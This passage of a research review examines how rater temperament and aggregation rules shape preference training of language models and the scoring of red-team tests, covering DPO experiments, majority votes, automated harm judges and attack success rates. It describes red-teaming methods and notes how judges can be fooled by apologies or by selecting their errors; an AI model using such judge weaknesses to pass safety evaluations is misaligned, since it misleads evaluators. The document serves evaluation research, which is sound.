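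To compare the formats, the researchers turned each person's two separate scores into a choice. In the table, kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judgements compared | Same choice | Same choice, or at least one "no preference" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, separate scores | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two people, direct choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
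| The same person in both formats | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

People agreed no better on direct choices than on raw scores. Kappa was 0.43 for direct choices that included the strength of the preference and 0.48 for raw scores. Direct choices cancel out a rater's severity, which might be expected to improve agreement, but severity may have varied little in this group, or the two replies may often have been so close in quality that choosing was hard.

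More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a person's choices in one format matched her own choices in the other only slightly better than they matched a classmate's. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats measure different things, and they note that raters mostly disagreed on different items in each. But they never had the same person repeat a format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. Also, with only two raters per item, one careless answer can make an item look disputed.

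Either way, much of the disagreement between two raters on items like these may not come from a lasting difference between them. The annotators were also students on one course and had only a general instruction to judge "quality". A sample of the public would probably differ more in taste.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The most direct test is to train one model on one group's ratings and another on a different group's, then compare the models' outputs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 raters, about half from the United States and half from Germany.

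The raters judged a language model's answers to prompts about gender, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" The model had no safety training, and for some answers the researchers had told it to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers ranged from warm to openly hostile. Each rater saw five of the 1,761 answers, and each answer had about three raters on average. Raters said how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware (recognising and considering the user's feelings), sensitive, stereotyped and helpful.

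A regression compared groups of raters while accounting for differences between individuals. The table gives odds ratios for two of the five questions. A ratio below 1 means the first group was less likely to agree.

| Raters compared | "Toxic" | "Emotionally aware" |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 0.82 (p = 0.002) | 1.01 (p = 0.86) |
| Conservatives with liberals | 0.94 (p = 0.50) | 1.27 (p = 0.01) |
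| Black with white raters | 1.02 (p = 0.88) | 1.44 (p = 0.001) |

The first figure means that men's odds of calling an answer toxic were 18 per cent lower than women's, although Ali and colleagues report it as men finding answers 18 per cent less toxic. If 40 per cent of women called an answer toxic, about 35 per cent of men would.

Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity. Ali and colleagues gave their raters a definition of toxicity that covers both rudeness and attacks on groups, so the opposite reactions that conservatives in Sap's study had to vulgar and racist posts could have cancelled out here. The political difference in emotional awareness is less secure than the other significant results in the table. The researchers ran 70 such tests across the five questions, so three or four should reach p < 0.05 by chance.

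They then trained seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of answers. For a prompt x with a higher-rated answer y⁺ and a lower-rated answer y⁻, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

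Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is that probability before this training, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than before to give the higher-rated answer and less likely to give the other.

Each group supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, then scored the trained models' outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

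| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) |
| White rather than Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) |

Differences between raters carried over to the models trained on their ratings, but the effects seemed limited to the quality the raters had judged. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware, and models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness were no less toxic.

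The p-values show that the result holds across the seven models, but not that it would hold with new raters, because all seven models learned from the same ratings. If the women in this sample happened to be stricter than women in general, all seven models would reflect it. Women also disagreed a lot among themselves, as did men. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, toxicity ratings scored 0.38 within each group. Splitting the raters at random and training models on each half would show how large a difference arises by chance.

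The way DPO pairs answers may also have reintroduced the effect of rater severity. Each rater saw only five randomly drawn answers and would rarely have seen two answers to the same prompt, so most training pairs must have compared one person's rating with another's. In such pairs, a strict rater's severity doesn't cancel out.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge is a bigger problem for the results on emotional awareness. Conservative and Black raters had found the original answers more emotionally aware than other raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous raters may approve of answers that others find cold, so that a model learns less from their ratings, or GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to those white liberals would give. The researchers had two human experts check 50 outputs and found 85 per cent agreement with its scores, but this doesn't show whether Black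 or conservative readers would agree. To find out, members of each group would have to judge the outputs of both models without knowing which model produced them.

The study used unusually hostile material, so its results give a rough upper limit on the differences to expect between ordinary groups of raters. However, it did not measure conflict orientation or agreeableness, and a pool of raters selected for one of these temperament traits might differ more from a pool with the opposite trait than women differ from men.

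### Averages, majority votes and other choices

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of combining ratings of the same answer. Training with each of them made the models less toxic.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
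| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They report that preserving disagreement worked 53 per cent better than taking a majority vote, and conclude that disagreement is a signal worth keeping. But keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many labels. Requiring full agreement leaves very few labels, because raters gave identical ratings to only about 15 per cent of answers.

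The average is a fairer comparison for the majority vote, because both leave one label per answer. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though a single average hides the disagreement, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the strength of people's judgements. For example, if one rater strongly agrees that an answer is toxic (5) and two disagree (2), the most common rating is 2, which ignores the first rater's judgement, while the average is 3.

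Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, so the result was predictably close to picking one rater's score. Majority voting might do better with twenty raters and a yes-or-no question.

Lower toxicity also does not mean fairer representation. A majority vote would have suppressed some people's views, and the researchers did not ask those people whether they preferred the resulting model.

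Other technical choices mattered at least as much as who the raters were. The table shows the differences between the reported averages. The last row compares DPO with GRPO, which rewards each answer according to its rating instead of comparing answers in pairs.

| Change to the training | Extra reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
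| Average instead of majority vote | 0.071 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

In commercial training, differences between raters may also affect labels less if the answers they compare are similar. Ali and colleagues cite a study of 21 leading language models and 15,000 people in five countries, which found that the models' preferences varied much less than people's did. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering models towards chosen values, similarly reports that training on a single reward tends to make outputs more uniform. If two answers are equally courteous, a conflict-avoidant rater has no rude answer to reject. Raters' attitudes to hostility would matter most early in training, or when a developer deliberately provokes the model.

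### Sampling, weighting, juries and personalisation

The simplest remedy is to recruit a representative sample of raters, but developers can't always do this. OpenAI said that for legal reasons it couldn't hire its contractors by demographic criteria. A sample that matches the census may still be unrepresentative in temperament, because people who hate conflict may turn down work that involves reading abuse. If replacing men's ratings with women's changes toxicity by 0.035, correcting the gender balance of a pool that is 60 per cent male should change it by much less.

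Developers can instead give more weight to ratings from people who are scarce in the pool. If 70 of 100 raters avoid conflict and the target is an even split, each avoidant rater gets a weight of 50/70, or 0.71, and each approaching rater 50/30, or 1.67. Uneven weights make the results noisier. The usual formula for the effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

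where w here stands for a rater's weight in the data. It gives 84 in this case, so the weighting costs about as much precision as losing 16 raters.

Weighting also gives every user the same compromise. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, giving avoidant and approaching raters equal weight would train the reward model to score the blunt and polite answers equally, although neither group thinks they are equally good.

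Another option, used by a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF, is to protect whichever group would be worst off. In the earlier example of a minority that valued a blunt answer at −4 while everyone else valued it at +1, this rule would choose the polite answer. But it would make the same choice if the minority valued the blunt answer at −0.1, so one group's mild dislike can override everyone else's preference. The developer must also decide in advance which groups count.

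Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model to predict how each rater would label a text. The developer then chooses a jury from these simulated raters and uses its verdict. A developer could require that half the jurors be people who avoid conflict, and could change the jury later without collecting new labels. Others can also inspect the choice of jurors, whereas nobody chooses the composition of an ordinary rater pool. Ali and colleagues cite the work as evidence that modelling individuals recovers minority views that majority voting loses. But the verdicts depend on accurate predictions, and GPT-4.1's predictions for individual raters in *PluriHarms* were often far off.

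Personalisation gives each user a model that fits their own preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe work by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that distinguished users with divergent preferences and outperformed existing reward models by 10 to 25 per cent. This gain in predicting preferences doesn't establish that users are better off. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalisation makes sense only if people have stable preferences, and not if they merely read the question differently.

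Of these remedies, averaging has the best support from training experiments, and it needs no extra labels if the developer already collects graded scores from several raters. Distributional reward models are a useful addition because they flag answers people disagree about. Juries and personalisation could do more for a minority that is strongly bothered by hostility, but they rely on predictions of individual taste that are still rough.

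### One standard or several for hostile content

Better ways of combining ratings don't settle whether everyone should get the same model or whether, for example, an assistant should insult people who enjoy it and be courteous to everyone else.

One argument for a common standard is that hostile output often targets someone other than the user. If a student asks for jokes about a classmate's weight, a model personalised to the student would apply the student's tolerance for such jokes, although the classmate would bear the harm. A common standard is also easier to test, because a red-team rater can check an output against a written rule without knowing who the user is.

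The opposing argument is that a common standard imposes somebody's values on everybody. Hagendorff (2025) accepts this and defends the practice in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that training a model to avoid hate speech and harassment builds in liberal concerns with harm and fairness, and leaves out conservative concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. In his view, neutrality is neither possible nor desirable, because a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm.

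Hagendorff offers no new data, and he concedes that many studies of political bias in language models use poor methods. The evidence from raters only partly supports his view. As he would expect, conservatives in Sap's study were more lenient than liberals about racist posts, but the studies did not find conservatives more lenient about vulgar posts, requests to an assistant or answers about gender. A rule against insulting people may therefore have wider support than a rule about which jokes are racist.

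Chalkidis found that the companies mostly set the goals for their models themselves. He also describes a shift from human labels to feedback from language models, which in Anthropic's case apply a written list of principles called a constitution. This feedback depends less on the temperament of hundreds of raters and more on the views of the few people who write the principles. If the principles are published, outsiders can read them and object, which they can't do with the tastes of anonymous raters.

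Personalisation is easiest to justify when the user is the only target of the rudeness and has asked for it, as with a tutor in the style of a drill sergeant. A ban would deprive that user of something harmless and protect nobody. But an explicit request is much better evidence of what a user wants than a guess from past ratings. If a model wrongly guesses that a struggling pupil enjoys banter, it may humiliate them, whereas a user wrongly assumed to dislike banter misses little more than a joke. So it makes sense to limit abuse of other people in the same way for every user, and to be polite to users unless they ask otherwise.

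People may stop wanting something they explicitly asked for. Their ratings of the same reply can change over time, and a user who asks for harsh criticism in a good mood may not want it after a bad day. A rudeness setting should therefore be easy to switch off and should not apply when a user seems to be in distress.

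## Red-team judgements: who attacks and who scores the result

The result of a red-team test depends on both the testers, who decide what to try, and the scorers, who decide which of the resulting outputs are harmful. A tester who hates quarrels may never think of goading an assistant until it insults her, in which case the test misses that failure however strict the scorers are. Even if a more combative tester provokes the insult, a lenient scorer may judge it harmless.

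### What testers think of trying

In an early large test at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and collected 38,961 attempts (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The researchers let the workers choose their own topics and encouraged them to stay within what they felt they could handle.

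About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts, so the dataset largely reflects what those few people thought to try. Some reused one question with a few words changed, which makes sense when pay depends on the number of conversations. Some were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies, though the main comparisons between models held after a statistical correction for this. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code.

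Little is known about the red-team testers. Only 115 of them answered a demographic survey, and because it was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link even age or gender to the attack attempts. Letting testers avoid upsetting topics protects them, but topics that many of them find upsetting will then be tested less.

Testers also draw on their own experience when writing prompts. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people from stereotyped groups tested models for prejudice against their own group, using prompts based on discrimination they had experienced or feared. The work increased their distress and made them more conscious of stigma. Five participants, a quarter of the total, reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. If people like them stopped testing, the pool of testers would shift towards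 people least distressed by such material.

It isn't clear that personal experience makes an attack more successful. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 testers hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. A program generated each tester's instructions, which named the rule to break, how hard to push and, for some rules, which ethnic or gender group the model should be led to attack. The study assigned half of the attacks on each group to testers from that group. Those testers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations, compared with 29 per cent for outsiders, a difference that could easily be chance. Assigning targets spread the attempts evenly over the groups, but the study therefore can't show what testers would have tried on their own.

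### Testers and reviewers scoring the same conversations

Anthropic's crowdworkers also scored their own attacks. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of "harmful". At the end, they rated how successful they had been, from 0 to 4. Anthropic used their choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, which then scored every reply.

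Among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were clearly harder to attack by the reward model's scores, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The developers had trained these models to score well on this kind of reward model, so its scores may overstate their resistance to attack. The testers' ratings avoid that problem, but they may reflect how ambitious each tester's goal was.

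To see whether other people would agree with the testers, the researchers took 1,000 of the conversations and had three reviewers rate the success of each. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Ratings compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Tester and three reviewers, five-point scale | 0.32 |
| Tester and three reviewers, success or failure | 0.49 |
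| Three reviewers only, success or failure | 0.55 |

Agreement rose a little when they excluded the rating from the tester, who knew the plan and may have wanted it to have worked. The reviewers still agreed only moderately with each other. The question probably explains some of the disagreement, because reviewers had to judge how far the tester had made the assistant "say something bad". One reviewer might call the insulting percentage answer bad, while another might reserve the word for dangerous information.

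Lack of knowledge is another likely cause. The researchers didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge an answer about explosives or drugs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the same concern and adds that attackers could exploit raters' inconsistency if harm scores depend on a request's wording.

### Matching scorers to the group under attack

In STAR, the scorers had a written rule to apply. One such rule forbade the chatbot to single out an individual for bullying, for example through "mean or shaming language", and the remark about the ten-year-old would probably break it. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an index similar to kappa) of 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for a yes-or-no judgement.

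When a tester tried to turn the model against a particular group, annotators from that group normally scored the conversation. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues also had annotators from outside the group score some of these conversations. The table shows how often each kind of annotator said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Annotators from the group | Outsiders |
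|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% (p < 0.01) |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% (p = 0.37) |

For the two rules together, the paper gives a rate of 45 per cent for annotators from the group but three different rates for outsiders: 30 per cent in the text, and 39 and 38 per cent in two tables. An overall rate must lie between the rates for its parts, and none of the three outsider figures does. The real gap is probably four or five percentage points, not fifteen. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had annotators of both kinds, so differences between the conversations could also explain some of the gap.

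The annotators' written explanations suggest that the two pools noticed different things. Members of the group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to flag a model that failed to contradict a prejudiced user, and more likely to excuse one that added a disclaimer. If this pattern is real, replacing one pool with the other would change which outputs fail as well as how many.

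Two annotators scored each conversation. If their scores were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators often traced the dispute to a word in the rule, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. A majority vote would have hidden such disputes, which a developer can settle by rewriting the rule.

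However, Weidinger and colleagues judged arbitration by the quality of the reasoning and didn't test whether arbitration made verdicts more accurate or more repeatable. An arbitrator who has read both arguments is no longer an independent rater. Her temperament might even matter more at this stage if people who dislike conflict look for a compromise, but nobody has tested that.

Some annotators also excused the model because the tester had forced or tricked it, even though the form told them to judge the chatbot and disregard whether the user broke the rule. People are similarly lenient towards someone who answers rudeness with rudeness. The annotators' judgements suggest that an instruction may not completely remove this leniency.

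### Majority votes on borderline outputs

Many tests take a majority vote among raters, which reduces random error. But if the whole pool of raters is strict or lenient, voting can exaggerate that tendency.

In an invented example, lenient raters call a borderline output harmful 30 per cent of the time, and strict raters do so 60 per cent of the time. If three raters judge independently and each says "harmful" with probability p, the chance that at least two of them do so is

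$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is 0.027 + 0.189, or about 22 per cent, for lenient raters and 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65 per cent, for strict raters. The table compares the majority vote with other rules.

| Rule for calling an output harmful | Lenient raters | Strict raters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| At least two of three | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| At least one of three | 66% | 94% | 28 |
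| All three | 3% | 22% | 19 |

The vote widens the gap because it pushes each pool towards the verdict that most of its members favour. Adding more raters of the same kind widens it further: with five raters, the figures are 16 and 68 per cent. On clearer outputs, the vote narrows the gap. If lenient raters object 5 per cent of the time and strict raters 10 per cent, a vote of three reduces these rates to about 1 and 3 per cent.

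The effect on a whole test depends on how many outputs are borderline. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are plainly harmful, 850 are plainly harmless and 100 are borderline. The attack success rate is about 7.2 per cent with three lenient raters and about 11.5 per cent with three strict raters. Mixed panels fall in between. Two lenient raters and one strict rater would flag 34 per cent of the borderline outputs, while two strict raters and one lenient rater would flag 50 per cent.

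These figures assume that raters judge borderline outputs independently. If instead all lenient raters objected to the same 30 per cent of those outputs, and all strict raters to the same 60 per cent, a vote would leave the gap at 30 points. Real panels probably fall between these cases, so 43 points is close to the largest gap that a vote of three could produce here. Reporting the average share of raters who object would keep the gap at 30 points in either case.

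### When agreement differs from model to model

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, give figures that show whether such gaps are realistic. Their 26 testers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with images, and sent each to four models. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. Each response received about 16 ratings.

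In their regression, the estimated standard deviation of annotator strictness is 0.66 on the log-odds scale. If a typical annotator would call a certain response harmful 45 per cent of the time, an annotator one standard deviation more lenient would do so 30 per cent of the time, and one a standard deviation stricter would do so 61 per cent of the time. The invented raters above therefore differ about as much as two ordinary annotators in this study might.

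Agreement also varied between models. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha next to each model's attack success rate.

| Model | Attack success rate | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 |

Van Doren and Ford attribute Claude's low alpha to its many refusals. Annotators marked refusals separately from harmless answers, and over half of the disagreements about Claude were over which of these two labels applied. Neither label counts as a successful attack, so these disagreements don't affect Claude's attack success rate, and the low alpha doesn't necessarily make that rate the least trustworthy. Refusals can explain the low alpha only if its calculation treated them as a separate level, and the paper is unclear on this.

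Alpha can also fall simply because a model is safe. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Alpha can be lower for one model than for another even when annotators disagree equally often about both. Suppose that two annotators give different yes-or-no verdicts on 6 per cent of each model's responses. If 62 per cent of one model's responses are harmful, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 47 per cent of all its responses, and alpha is 0.87. If only 11 per cent of the other model's responses are harmful, the chance figure is about 20 per cent and alpha is 0.69.

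Pixtral's figure has a different cause. Many of the disagreements about its outputs were at the top of the scale, where annotators disagreed about how severe the harm was, not whether there was any. Alpha for the full scale doesn't show how often raters disagreed on whether an output was harmful at all, which readers need to know to judge a comparison between models.

Differences in strictness are unlikely to change the ranking of these four models, because the same annotators scored them all. A strict annotator raises every model's rate, and no plausible change of raters would close the gap between 11 and 62 per cent. Comparisons between studies with different annotators are riskier. If every annotator were one standard deviation stricter, Claude's rate would rise from 11 to about 16 per cent, more than halfway to GPT-4o's, by a rough calculation that allows for differences between prompts.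 A random group of 17 people would rarely be that much stricter than another, but a group recruited for its sensitivity to harm might be.

Close results are also less reliable. On prompts with images, Claude's rate was 7 per cent and GPT-4o's was 8 per cent. If raters were stricter about the kind of response that one model tends to give, a few disputed responses could reverse that order.

### Automated judges

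Human scoring is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an automated judge, a program that decides whether an output is harmful. It may search for refusal phrases, or it may be a classifier or a prompted language model. An automated judge removes the variation between people because the same program scores every output with the same settings. But it also fixes one boundary between harmful and harmless, which comes from the prompt or from labels that people gave earlier. If strict raters supplied those labels, the judge will apply their strict standard to new outputs.

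Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming to see where their definitions of harmfulness came from. Only five papers developed their own, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the program. Thirteen of the 76 papers used human annotators.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges on the same outputs, which came from 520 harmful requests, two models and two attacks, one of which rarely worked. The first author also labelled the 1,040 outputs from that attack by hand. All eight judges agreed on 928 of these outputs, so the differences came from the other 112. The table shows attack success rates for some of the judges.

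| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 when scored by the HarmBench classifier, but less safe when scored by OpenAI's moderation filter. The human labels show little difference between the models.

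The scorers disagree partly because they count different things as harmful. The phrase search counts every answer that lacks a refusal phrase. The human annotator counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted any answer to a weapons or hacking request that gave steps, even useless ones. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear. Two programs flagged the story for violence, and two others classified it as parody.

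The reversal between the two models has more to do with mistakes and gaps in coverage. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, mostly fake news or fake reviews. The moderation filter, which checks the answer without the request, flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 answers, nearly all refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the two models scored within a point of each other on the other six programs.

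The researchers also tried a classifier for toxic language, which flagged 3 of the 1,040 outputs and none of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions in inoffensive words. A test for dangerous instructions, in turn, would miss the insulting percentage answer.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, provide a way to think about these results. They distinguish the criterion that a test is meant to apply from the judge, human or automated, that stands in for it. Suppose a share u of a model's outputs meets the criterion. If the judge catches a share d of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the reported attack success rate is

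$$u d + (1 - u) f$$

If d and f are the same for two models, and d is larger than f, the model with more harmful outputs gets the higher rate. If d or f differs between the models, the order can change. Suppose 10 per cent of model A's outputs and 6 per cent of model B's are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful outputs from each. If the judge also wrongly flags 2 per cent of A's harmless outputs but 8 per cent of B's, because B mentions the dangerous thing it is refusing to help with, A scores 10.8 per cent and B scores 12.9 per cent, even though B is safer. The same could happen with human scorers who react to a model's tone.

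*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even larger errors. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22 per cent. Four other judges, tested against these labels, did little better than chance on average. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test, because it leaves out the easy refusals that the first judge had passed. But some attack methods generate many outputs and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful, which tends to select the judge's mistakes and inflate the success rate.

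Tone also affects automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that an apology at the start of an answer could shift judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Language models judging the same output also disagree with each other, as people do. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that this disagreement was high, and that the models were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on problems with financial advice.

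### What a report should disclose about its scorers

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, including whether it depends on compliance with the request or on likely consequences. They also recommend reporting the judge's prompt, its version and the cutoff score for a successful attack. With one of their judges, which scored outputs from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3 per cent when only scores of 5 did.

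The evidence on human scorers suggests some further items:

- how many people scored each output, how the researchers recruited them and what expertise they had
- whether testers scored their own attacks
- whether scorers saw the whole conversation or only the last reply
- how the researchers combined the scores, and how many outputs changed verdict with one vote more or less
- how often scorers disagreed on whether an output was harmful, separately for each model
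- how strict each scorer was on a common set of outputs
- how many people declined the work or skipped items.

The common set is the most useful of these for comparing two reports. If both pools of scorers judged the same 100 outputs, readers could see how much of the difference between the reports' attack success rates might come from the scorers.

No published red-team study appears to link scorers' conflict orientation or temperament to their verdicts. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers how the work made them feel, and got 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". They didn't compare these feelings with the reviewers' verdicts, and reviewers could skip conversations after a preview, which may have kept distress low. In STAR, about a third of participants reported anxiety when asked about disabilities, but the paper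 doesn't compare their verdicts with other people's. Van Doren and Ford measured how much annotators differed in strictness, but didn't examine why. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, but these people rated requests rather than a model's replies.

Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work, because each scorer already judges many outputs. They could add a short questionnaire on conflict and temperament, then compare each scorer's verdicts on insulting replies with their verdicts on polite but dangerous instructions, to separate a dislike of insults from general strictness.
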